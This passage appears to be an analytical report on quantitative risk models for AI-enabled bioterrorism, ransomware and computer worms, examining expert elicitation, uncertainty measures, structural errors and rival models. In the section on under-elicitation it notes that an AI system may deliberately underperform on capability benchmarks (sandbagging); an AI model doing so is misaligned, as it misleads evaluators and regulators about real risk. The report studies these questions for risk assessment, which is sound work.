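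Righetti expects the attempt rate to be harder to estimate than the other parameters. The public record misses some plots, partly because US state and local authorities do not have to report the ideologically motivated crimes they stop. Terrorism also comes in waves, which can be large. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so a rate estimated at the start of that decade would have been less than a third of the actual rate by its end. Few people can tell a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-10,000 chance by judgement alone. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information have more ways to narrow the estimate.

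Deaths are hard to estimate because it is unclear how much weight to give the very largest epidemics. The subject-matter experts Righetti cites thought that a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the history of natural epidemics implies. He suggests that a virus capable of causing one may be much harder to design on purpose.

The small share for escalation is misleading because Righetti's smooth range averages the two possible answers to a yes-or-no question, whether known virus designs could cause an epidemic at all. His interviewees were as divided on this question as his survey respondents, though part of the dispute may come from the survey's wording. Some respondents who were more than 95% confident cited past strains such as COVID-19, which would not necessarily cause a new pandemic today. Others were unsure whether to allow for public health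 measures. Righetti also withholds some of his reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders cannot fully check his 20% estimate for escalation.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Eleven people reviewed the model in March and April 2025: six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. Righetti recruited a convenience sample of experts but looked for differing views. Each reviewer read a draft of his reasoning and gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every parameter in every scenario. They then saw the results their numbers implied and gave final estimates, which could differ from the model's results. After seeing a summary of everyone's answers, they could revise their own.

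The table gives the experts' final estimates. Each figure is the median of the six answers to that question.

| Result | Baseline | Spread | Scenario A | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 75,000 [20,000–238,000] | 12 | 350,000 [50,000–850,000] | 17 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.2% [0.01–1%] | 100 | 0.6% [0.08–4.3%] | 54 |
| Expected deaths per year | 5,000 [58–237,000] | 4,100 | 7,000 [500–550,000] | 1,100 |

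The experts' baseline range for expected deaths has a spread of 4,100, compared with 240 for Righetti's. Their range for the chance of an epidemic has a spread of 100, so by the square-root rule, their range for an epidemic's death toll would need a spread of about 1,000, ten times his. Severity would then account for about 70% of the experts' log-variance. This is only a rough inference, because the experts' estimates could depart from the model, but it suggests that they are mainly uncertain about how bad an epidemic would be.

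The reviewers' median estimates for single parameters were mostly close to Righetti's. The median superforecaster gave STEM graduates an attempt rate of 0.01 to 1 per million a year, about three times Righetti's figures but with the same hundredfold range. Both groups of reviewers thought the chance of escalation depends on who the attacker is, whereas Righetti uses one value for all three types of attacker. Individual answers varied much more, and some reviewers' 90% intervals for the same parameter did not overlap.

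Righetti's group ranges don't show this disagreement. If three reviewers give intervals of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, the median low end is 10 and the median high end is 100, so the group's range is the same as the middle reviewer's. Drawing equally often from each reviewer's distribution, as Murray and colleagues do with their experts, would give an interval of about 1.5 to 650. The group ranges therefore describe how uncertain a typical reviewer is, and a reader who trusts all the reviewers equally would need a wider range.

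Medians calculated separately for each question can also be inconsistent with each other, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. In scenario A, which does not make epidemics deadlier, the experts' median chance of an epidemic triples, but their median for expected deaths rises only 1.4-fold. To find the typical expert's view of uplift, an analyst should calculate uplift from each expert's answers first and then take the median.

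The reviewers' broad agreement with Righetti is weak confirmation, since they had read his reasoning first. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters who had not seen his estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

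The fivefold rise is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the survey question covers epidemics caused by anyone, while his 0.15% baseline covers only those caused by lone actors and very small groups. His lower threshold of 10,000 deaths hardly affects the comparison, because about 95% of the epidemics in his model kill more than 100,000 people. The experts surveyed estimated the overall risk directly, so the results cannot show which parameter makes them uncertain.

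Estimated risk may rise less than proportionally with laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift from AI assistance in a future laboratory trial with only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Similarly, raising the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates fivefold in Righetti's model, with every other central input unchanged, increases the chance of an epidemic 1.8-fold, because biology PhDs make most of the capable attempts and their number stays the same.

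### Which factor carries the uplift in the cyber models

Murray and colleagues divide the effect of AI among their four factors using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. They take logarithms because the factors multiply, so each contribution reduces to the logarithm of that factor's own increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the chance of success, losses would rise eightfold, and the method would attribute a third of the rise to the attackers and two thirds to the chance of success. The absolute values of the published shares always add up to 100%, whether losses rise eightfold or by 8%, so a factor with a large share may have changed very little.

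No factor dominates across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts expected attackers to limit their attempts for fear of detection, or to lack the infrastructure for more. The table shows how the estimates change when attackers have the best AI systems of October 2025.

| Scenario | Expected loss | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
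| Phishing by amateurs | Largest relative rise | One of the two largest rises in the number of attacks |
| Data breach | Rises | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Sale of stolen logins | Rises | At least one factor falls |
| Denial of service | Rises | At least one factor falls |
| Ransomware, small firms | Rises | More attackers and many more successes |
| Ransomware, large firms | Falls | Hardly any more attackers, and AI tools hinder them |
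| Disruption of small infrastructure | Rises | Successful attacks rise more than for large infrastructure |
| Disruption of large infrastructure | Rises | More attackers, but little help with sophisticated exploits |
| Espionage by states | Falls | All four factors fall |

The falls are partly an artefact of the simulated experts' narrower ranges, which cut off the long tails of the baseline. The Shapley values are calculated by comparing means, so this change in the shape of the range counts as an effect of the AI system.

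### Which factor makes the cyber estimates uncertain

Murray and colleagues use Borgonovo's delta index, a moment-independent measure, to analyze the width of the range. They report that fixing any single factor does not explain the distribution, and conclude that all four contribute similarly. This conclusion does not follow, because four unequal contributions could also leave no single factor sufficient to explain the distribution.

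As a check, the table applies the log-variance method to the ranges that the simulated experts gave for ransomware against small firms. It uses recovery costs, which make up most of the damage. Shares are rounded.

| Factor | Range with AI of 2025 | Share | Range with both benchmarks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 4–58 | 27% | 5–64 | 31% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 71–588 | 16% | 72–712 | 26% |
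| Chance of success | 0.4–15% | 45% | 1.3–18% | 33% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28–1.8 million | 13% | $0.38–1.5 million | 10% |
| Total loss per year | $9 million–$1.7 billion | | $30 million–$2.9 billion | |

For 2025 AI, the chance of success contributes more than three times as much to the spread as the recovery cost does. The square-root rule gives a total spread of 200, close to the published 199, so treating the factors as independent seems to introduce little error here.

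In the baseline, the three steps with the widest ranges are gaining initial access (25–90%), running malicious code (20–90%) and gaining higher privileges (25–90%). Together they contribute nearly nine tenths of the log-variance of the chance of success. Murray and colleagues attribute the wide range for privileges to a lack of good statistics.

The table also qualifies their finding that uncertainty grows with AI capability, because this holds in dollars but not in ratios. The interval for total loss widens from about $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, but the ratio of its high end to its low end falls from 199 to 96, since the low end more than triples while the high end rises by two thirds. Better AI makes very small losses less plausible in these estimates.

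### Human and simulated experts

The ranking might change if humans made the estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts about the same ransomware scenario, and nine took part. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower.

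The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that probability estimates can differ only so much because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. With human estimates, the number of attackers and the damage would therefore probably account for a larger share of the width than in the table above.

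The difference between the human and simulated experts carries through to total loss. The human experts predicted much more uplift, in places more than ten times as much, and their distributions had longer tails. Their mean was above the 75th percentile of the draws, which happens in a lognormal distribution only when the 95th percentile is more than about 85 times the 5th. The other eight scenarios rely entirely on the simulated experts, so their ranges are probably too narrow and their loss estimates too low.

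Even the ranges given by human experts vary in how well they reflect what the experts know. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern by calculating the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and their distance from the group mean. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were apparently confident by habit, and a model that samples each expert equally often carries that confidence into its total. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was three times lower than the baseline, possibly because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

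### Computer worms

The worm model has fewer parameters. Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes and estimate the probability that each class is capable of launching a major data-damaging worm and the probability that at least one of its members would be willing to. They multiply the two to get the chance of an attack by that class. They then calculate the chance that at least one class attacks in a year and multiply it by the damage from the first major attack. They exclude later attacks because the first might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

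Halstead and Righetti compare a baseline with a hypothetical test result in which AI access lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop "elite exploits" within three months. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an elite one works against widely used software and spreads without any action by the user. They consider these exploits the main bottleneck for worms that spread this way.

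The modelers used three sets of estimates: their own, and those of the cybersecurity experts and the superforecasters on a panel. The 90% intervals for expected loss span one to two orders of magnitude, and the medians of the three sets are usually within a factor of ten of each other. The choice between lognormal and beta distributions typically changed the median by less than 20%.

The respondents did not estimate damage, however. Halstead and Righetti set it at $1 billion to $150 billion for both groups, a range of just over two orders of magnitude. Damage therefore probably accounts for most of the width, and some of the agreement between the groups comes from this shared input. The groups disagreed more about the parameters they did estimate, mainly the willingness of states and the capability of mid-tier attackers.

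Both disagreements are hard to settle by counting cases. There are few states, so their willingness depends on a handful of decisions. Halstead and Righetti assume that all members of a class are equally able, so their capability parameter becomes a yes-or-no question about the whole class, much like the question about virus designs in the epidemic model. They also say they should have separated the number of attackers from their willingness, since a larger class is more likely to have at least one willing member.

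The way the model combines the classes also changes which parameters matter as risk rises. If each of the five classes has a 1% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 4.9%, and doubling every class's chance almost doubles it. If each has a 10% chance, the total is 41%, and doubling them raises it only to 67%. As AI becomes more capable, uncertainty about damage therefore matters more relative to uncertainty about attackers. This happens because the model counts only the first attack, so the total cannot exceed 100%. A model that counted every attack would not have this limit.

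The panel also estimated risk without the model. Both waves had 13 superforecasters, with eight experts in the first and four in the second.

| Direct estimate for 2026 | Baseline | With elite exploits widely available | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, experts | 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Same, superforecasters | 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected loss from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
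| Same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The ratios are all between 3 and 4.5, but the baseline levels are much less certain. Multiplying the chances in the first two rows by damage of $10 billion to $100 billion gives a baseline loss of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. When the panel estimated the total directly, its answers were six to ten times higher. Halstead and Righetti find these totals implausible because they are about ten times the historical average.

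Very unlikely losses explain part of the gap. Both groups gave about a 0.1% chance to losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, this adds roughly $1 billion a year to the expected loss, as much as the historical average for all major worms.

The panel answered between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because AI systems became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

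### How much past attacks can tell

The three threats differ greatly in how many past events analysts can learn from. The table compares their 90% ranges for the AI-assisted case, using the simulated estimates for ransomware and scenario A for epidemics.

| | Ransomware, small firms | Worms | Lone-actor epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events | Many every year | Two since 2009 | None |
| Spread of harm per event | 7 | 150 | 100 |
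| Spread of expected annual harm | 199 | 10–100 | 254 |

Analysts can check a model of a frequent crime against real data, which they cannot do for the epidemic model. Murray and colleagues checked their ransomware model by calculating how much ransom its groups would collect. In the baseline, ten groups of ten people collect a total of about $20 million a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned the same amount per person, the total would be $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reports for 2024.

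The range for total ransomware risk is almost as wide as the range for epidemics, even though there are records of past ransomware attacks. These records mainly help estimate the damage from a successful attack, and even those estimates are inconsistent. Estimates of the average ransom payment range from about $550,000 to $2.7 million, and estimates of the share of victims who pay range from 30% to 56%. Attackers do not publish their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they detect, so the records provide little information about how many people attempt attacks or how often they succeed. These two quantities account for most of the range in the total.

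The record for worms contains two major attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and derive a base rate of about 13% a year. If such attacks occur at random at a constant rate, two in 16 years are consistent with rates from one every 45 years to one every two and a half years, an 18-fold range. Both attacks used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency a few weeks earlier, so they may not have been independent. The worm model's range is narrower more because the model has fewer factors and allows at most one attack a year than because the evidence is better.

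A record with no events is even less informative. Fifty years without a lone-actor epidemic would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 6% a year, which is 40 times Righetti's central estimate.

Even in cyber, the worst scenarios have no precedent. In a July 2026 report summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe considers catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. A catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. For ordinary cybercrime, GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (2026) provides a baseline for judging an increase due to AI. GovAI's list of threat models consists of these two reports and those on bioterrorism and worms, with none for chemical weapons or manipulation.

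## When the model's structure is wrong

The ranges for ransomware, worms and epidemics all depend on formulas that someone had to choose. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a formula has the right factors, the right links between them and all the routes to harm. A Monte Carlo simulation cannot measure this doubt, because every draw puts new values into the same formula.

Suppose a homeowner estimates her yearly chance of a burglary. She lists the front and back doors, gives each lock a range for its chance of failing, and runs 100,000 draws. The chances of failure vary between draws, but every draw assumes the house has only two ways in. If the cellar window doesn't latch, the simulation leaves out burglaries through it, and running more draws or widening the ranges for the locks would not add them. A sensitivity analysis would not reveal the window either, because the model has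 no parameter for it. She could also get a link wrong, for instance by treating the locks as independent when one key opens both, or leave out a whole scenario, such as theft by a guest.

Her 90% interval therefore has a 90% chance of containing the true value only if the formula is right. If there is an 80% chance that the formula is right, and the true value always lies outside the interval when it is wrong, the interval has a 72% chance of containing the true value. Nobody knows the actual probability that the formula is right, so she can't correct the interval by widening it a fixed amount.

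Structural errors can also make an estimate too high. If the homeowner forgets that she has a large dog, her estimate leaves out an obstacle to burglars. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, raised this objection to early work on AI and biological weapons. Most of the studies they reviewed tested whether the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 helped people find information or plan an attack. They knew of no study that connected these early stages to later ones, such as making and releasing an agent. Those chatbots are long out of date, but the objection does not depend on how capable they were. Righetti's chain partly answers it by including the later stages. Touzet and colleagues find the same gap more widely in published AI risk scenarios, which usually do not run all the way from hazard to harm. They also find that analysts tend to quantify whatever they can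 measure.

### From 560 combinations to nine models

Murray and colleagues take the attacker, target and method of each cyber scenario from existing lists, such as a five-level list of attackers. Combining the lists gives 560 possible scenarios, of which they modelled nine.

Murray and colleagues first removed implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favoured those that were common in the past. From the rest, they chose scenarios in which they expected AI to improve attackers' abilities, let them work at a larger scale or make something new possible. They refined the list with four cybersecurity experts. The nine chosen scenarios are 1.6% of the combinations but probably cover a much larger share of the harm, since many of the others rarely occur. Murray and colleagues do not estimate that share or the total cyber risk. They studied a few scenarios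 in detail, rather than covering more, because experts could make credible estimates only for detailed scenarios.

This matters when someone compares the results with a limit on total risk. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how each scenario relates to the class it represents, then converting the overall limit into one for the model. If a regulator sets a limit of $1 billion a year for all AI-enabled cybercrime, and an analyst thinks the nine scenarios cover between 10% and 60% of the total, the limit for the nine could be anywhere from $100 million to $600 million. The simulations don't include this sixfold range.

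Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours scenarios with precedents. Experts have suggested that AI could bring new attackers, targets and methods all at once, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI worm. Murray and colleagues think the bias may be justified over the next twelve months, because such scenarios are probably a small part of the risk.

That defence works better for estimates of today's risk than for estimates of uplift. Suppose the nine scenarios make up 40% of losses without AI but only 25% with it, because attackers move into new kinds of crime. If AI doubles losses in the nine scenarios, total losses rise 3.2-fold, but an analyst who scaled up from the nine by a fixed factor would report a doubling.

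Righetti also leaves out scenarios, but deliberately. The omission is harmless unless someone treats his figure of 0.15% a year as the chance of any biological attack.

### Routes that the model leaves out

The cyber models combine probabilities with AND gates for steps the attacker must all complete and OR gates for alternative techniques. A third kind, which Murray and colleagues call a CHOICE gate, applies when using one technique rules out the others. For example, a thief who smuggles data out on a USB stick may not risk sending it over the network too.

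A leak term is the probability of success by some route that the analyst did not list. With two techniques that work with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a leak of λ, the chance of success at an OR gate is

1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In the earlier example, techniques that work 30% and 20% of the time gave a 44% chance of success. With a 10% leak, the chance rises to about 50%. Murray and colleagues say that modellers would normally include a leak term, but they set it to zero at both AND and OR gates for simplicity. They do not claim to have found every path.

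The simplification matters for the five-step attack with a 50% chance of success at each step. The table adds a 2% leak for the attack as a whole.

| | No leak | 2% leak | 2% leak that AI raises to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Chance with AI (60% at each step) | 7.8% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Ratio between the two | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Chance without AI after a defence cuts one step to 5% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

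The leak can raise or lower the estimated uplift, depending on whether AI helps with the unlisted routes. Its effect on the last row is larger, and leaving out the leak always makes safeguards look better than they are. Without a leak, the defence appears to remove 90% of the risk, but with a leak it removes only 54%, because attackers who use other routes never meet it.

Investigators could estimate the leak term from incident reports. In this example, a 2% leak means that 38% of successful attacks used a route outside the model, so investigators who found that share could work backwards to the 2%. For lone-actor epidemics there are no successful attacks to count, so any leak term would be a guess.

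### How many steps to include

Murray and colleagues also had to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to estimate, and analysts can match each one to a benchmark. But every division commits the model to particular pathways and excludes others that an expert might have allowed for implicitly. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues keep dividing until an expert can estimate each step. They leave out steps that are useful but not necessary, and they do not divide a step when data already exist on how often the whole step succeeds.

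These rules are sensible but leave room for judgement, and the number of steps chosen affects uplift. If experts tend to say that AI raises the chance of success at any step by a fifth, the overall chance rises 1.7-fold in a model with three steps, 2.5-fold with five and 6.2-fold with ten. Careful experts would give smaller increases for smaller steps, but the model doesn't require this.

Dividing a stage into too many steps can also hide uplift, because Murray and colleagues skip steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. If a stage with a 50% chance of success were split into five steps of 87% each, they would skip all five. The model would then show no uplift for that stage, even though AI might double its chance of success.

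Expert reviewers catch wrong numbers more easily than missing steps. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was the only reviewer tested, and the false figures were in front of him. A test of the structure would delete a step or a route from the model and check whether the reviewer noticed.

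### An error shared by every scenario

All nine cyber models take benchmark scores as inputs. The scores may be too low because of under-elicitation, the failure to bring out everything the AI system can do. Evaluators may have put in too little effort, or the system may have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues treat the scores as accurate, but they warn that uncertainty about under-elicitation, if modeled explicitly, would be a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk, and that its influence "would dominate any other parameter".

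They do not calculate this, but their published ranges allow a rough test. I assume a 20% chance that an AI system with the scores of October 2025 could really solve both benchmarks. If it could, the middle of the estimated range for ransomware against small firms would be 2.4 times as high. In the simulation, this possibility accounts for only about 4% of the log-variance, less than any of the four ordinary factors, so the claim appears to be wrong within one scenario.

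Under-elicitation matters more when the scenarios are added together. With nine independent scenarios of equal size, each as uncertain as the ransomware one, errors in the ordinary factors partly cancel, because one scenario's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Under-elicitation raises all nine at once, so it doesn't cancel. It would contribute more than a tenth of the log-variance of the total, while each of the 36 ordinary factors would contribute between 1% and 5%. This shared error matters more as the analyst adds scenarios.

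The sensitivity measures for the cyber models cannot show any of this, because every draw uses the same benchmark scores. A total built from many scenarios looks more precise than the estimate for each scenario, and some of that precision is false.

### Attackers who respond to defences

A long dispute about how to model attackers' choices began with a US bioterrorism assessment that did not involve AI. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The analysts used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each event from the decision to attack through to the casualties, and experts supplied a probability for each branch. DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method.

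In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Research Council committee criticized the department's assessment for mathematical mistakes and for models more detailed than the data could support, but its main concern was how the assessment modeled terrorists. In the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, it objected that the event tree represented terrorists' deliberate choices as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage each choice would do.

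Suppose an attacker has 1,000 possible plans, of which 999 would kill ten people and one would kill 3,000. If all the plans are equally likely, an attack kills 13 people on average. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, and knows which plan does so, kills 3,000. The list of plans and the deaths from each are the same in both cases, so the 230-fold difference comes from how the model represents the attacker's choice.

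*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of planes as the weapon, and multiplying these by the deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. Multiplying is valid in itself, but any one plan can be unlikely even when some attack is likely, so the analyst has to add up the risk from all the plans. The estimate goes wrong if the experts spread their probability across the plans without considering what the attacker wants.

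The committee proposed three alternatives, which all produce the attacker's choice as an output of the model:

- a decision tree from the terrorist's point of view, in which he picks the branch with the greatest expected damage at each of his decisions, while defences and luck remain uncertain to him;
- an optimisation in three stages, in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever she has in place;
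- a game-theoretic model, in which both sides choose strategies and the consequences vary at random.

The earlier example of two targets, where the defender sees an 80% chance of an attack on A, shows how the second alternative changes a decision. She can now also divide her guards between the targets.

| Defence | Loss at A | Loss at B | Expected loss with fixed probabilities | Loss if the attacker sees the guards |
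|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 92 | 100 |
| All guards at A | 10 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Guards divided | 50 | 30 | 46 | 50 |

With fixed probabilities, putting all the guards at A is clearly best. Against an attacker who sees them and responds, dividing them is better.

DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review. It argued that its model did account for the terrorists' intelligence, because the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered terrorists' goals and decisions. It also polled other risk experts and concluded that using such probabilities as inputs was at worst debatable. Its strongest argument was that the committee's alternatives assume an attacker who knows which choices will cause the most damage. Biological attacks involve many steps with unintuitive effects, and even the US government's models could not always predict the consequences. A realistic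 model would need data on how much damage terrorists expect to cause, but nobody had such data.

The committee had partly anticipated this point. It called the three-stage model very conservative and noted that an attacker with some other goal would do less damage than the model predicts. This supports using the result as an upper bound. It gives less support for using the result to choose defences, since a defender who prepares only for the most damaging attack may neglect one that terrorists are more likely to attempt.

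A real attacker is somewhere between these two extreme assumptions. In the table, putting all the guards at A is the better defence unless there is more than a 72% chance that the attacker will see the guards and respond. A defender who can judge whether the chance is above or below 72% does not need to settle the wider dispute about whether an attacker's choice has a probability.

DHS also complained that the committee had called the department's method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report and then concluded that nobody should use the assessment for decisions. It pointed to a simpler analysis its staff had run in parallel, which agreed with 75% to 80% of the event tree's priorities. This is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on the details of the tree, but both analyses came from the same organisation and could share its assumptions. DHS later promised to adopt all the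 "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future assessments.

The committee's decision tree leaves out the frequency of attacks, so it can show which attack a terrorist would choose but not how many deaths to expect per year. To estimate that, an analyst would have to combine the tree with an attempt rate such as Righetti's.

Judging a safeguard against AI misuse within a single scenario is risky because attackers can switch to another. Suppose a defence stops 80 of 100 attacks on one kind of target, and half of the attackers it stops move to a target outside the model, where they succeed as often as they did before the defence. The model shows 80 attacks prevented, but the true number is 40. With nine of 560 combinations modelled, attackers have many others to switch to.

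### Similar chains, opposite verdicts

The disagreement between Bunn (2006) and Mueller (2009) on nuclear terrorism shows how much a model's structure can matter. Both multiply the probabilities of the steps between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. With illustrative inputs, Bunn calculated a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. Mueller listed about twenty obstacles and gave a group a 50% chance of getting past each one, which makes its chance of getting past all of them about one in a million. Righetti cites this disagreement alongside a similar one between Fouchier (2015) and Klotz (2015) about laboratory accidents.

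Mueller's figure is for one attempt and Bunn's is for a decade, but even a hundred attempts in a decade would raise Mueller's figure only to about 0.01%. Much of the difference comes from the models' structure. Bunn allows for several groups, repeated attempts and alternative ways of getting nuclear material, including theft and the black market. Each of these adds to the risk, while each extra obstacle in Mueller's list halves his estimate.

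If someone described the same task as five larger obstacles and an expert again answered 50% for each, the chance per attempt would be 3.1%, about 33,000 times Mueller's figure. People who are unsure tend to give answers near the middle of the scale, so the number of questions can determine the result. Sampling from a range around the 50% would not reveal this, because every draw uses the same number of obstacles.

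### Comparing and averaging rival models

Running a simulation cannot reveal errors in its structure, so the analyst needs outside evidence, for example from people who try to beat the defences. The National Research Council recommended red teaming, in which participants play the terrorists, as an inexpensive way for decision-makers to learn what they have overlooked. It also warned that red teaming reveals weaknesses without showing which defence is worth the money. The analyst can add any new route that a red team finds to the model as an extra path, and the rate at which new routes keep appearing gives some idea of how many remain.

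Another approach is to build several models and compare their results. Parnell and colleagues recommended this for bioterrorism, arguing that insights from multiple credible models may be the best basis for decisions. In Righetti's scenario A, for example, it is unclear how the attempt rate of STEM graduates changes when AI makes them eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The table gives the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by graduates under three possible relationships between laboratory success and attempt rate, with every other input at its central value.

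| Response of the attempt rate | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.34% |
| Doubles (Righetti's choice) | 0.69% |
| Rises elevenfold, in proportion to the success rate | 3.8% |

The choice of link changes the answer by a factor of 11. Readers can see from the table what the disagreement is about and decide which link is more plausible.

Model averaging combines the rows into one result. The analyst weights each model by her probability that it is the right one. In each draw, the simulation picks a model according to the weights, then draws that model's parameters. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, the average chance is about 1.4% a year, and the last row contributes more than two thirds of it. If she lowers the last row's weight to 10% and gives the difference to the middle row, the average falls to 0.9%. The average therefore depends mostly on the highest estimate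 and its weight. In the nuclear case, giving Bunn's 29% a weight of one tenth produces an average of at least 2.9% per decade, however low Mueller's figure is.

In principle, the weights should come from how well each model predicted past events, but this works poorly when the events are rare. Ten years without an epidemic, with such an AI system in wide use, would reduce the odds of the last row relative to the first by only about 30%. Averaging also covers only the models someone has thought of. All three rows here use the same chance of escalation, so an error in that factor would affect all of them.

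### Checking against events

Cyber models allow better checks. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage, but consistent yearly statistics show no change. That would be strong evidence against the model, and the modelers should review both the estimates and the list of variables. One of the nine models predicts that each attacker will carry out many more double-extortion ransomware attacks, in which criminals both lock and steal the victim's data, once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for threat intelligence firms to notice. They also hope to record predictions before uplift studies begin and compare them with the results.

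A mismatch between a model's estimates and actual events is more informative than a match. A total can be correct because the model omits both a route and an obstacle whose effects cancel out, and they may stop cancelling out once AI changes one of them. The cause of a change is also difficult to identify, because AI capabilities and attack statistics are both changing quickly. Murray and colleagues advise anyone who tries to identify it to record the best open and closed AI systems available at each date, since attackers may use them in different ways. Agreement between two estimation methods is weaker evidence than a match with events because, as they point out, both methods could be wrong.

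### Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the structural doubt that remains after all these checks. If X is the event and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate gives only P(X | A), the chance of the event if the argument is sound. Suppose a model puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.15%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is seriously wrong, in which case the annual chance would be 3%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.15% + 0.05 × 3%, or about 0.29%. That is nearly double the model's figure, and slightly more than half of it comes from the 5% chance of error.

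The two extra inputs are guesses, so it helps to try several values.

| Chance that the model is wrong | Risk 0.5% if wrong | Risk 3% if wrong | Risk 10% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.17% | 0.29% | 0.64% |
| 20% | 0.22% | 0.72% | 2.1% |

The true risk could also be lower than the model's figure, but this has much less effect when the estimate is already small, because the true risk can be many times higher than the estimate but cannot be below zero. If the risk were zero whenever the model was wrong, a 5% chance of error would lower the total only from 0.15% to 0.14%.

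The correction changes the interval too. Righetti's estimate of the chance of an epidemic has a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. If 5% of the draws came from a world in which the chance was 3%, the top of the interval would rise to 3%, while the bottom would hardly change.

An analyst can at least ask what rival models imply, or fall back on a simple base rate, in response to the objection that nobody can estimate the risk under a model that nobody has written down. The formula is most useful when a model gives a very low risk. If the model's figure were 0.001% instead of 0.15%, with the same 5% and 3%, the total would still be about 0.15%, and less than 1% of that would come from the model. Improving the safeguards that such a model includes would barely change the total, so the analyst's time would be better spent checking whether the model had missed something.

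## How far an evaluation result narrows the range

A capability evaluation produces a number, such as the share of security puzzles that an AI system solved or the share of novices who finished a laboratory task with its help. The analyst has to choose which parameter in the factor chain the result bears on, and then make an assumption to convert the result into a value for that parameter. In Righetti's model, a trial of laboratory skill bears on the laboratory success rate, on the assumption that students in a well-stocked laboratory succeed about as often as an attacker would. In the SaferAI models, puzzle scores bear on nearly every factor, and experts judge how much an AI system that can solve a given puzzle would help a criminal. These assumptions are also uncertain, so a precise test result can still leave a wide range for the parameter.

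### From a benchmark score to a success probability

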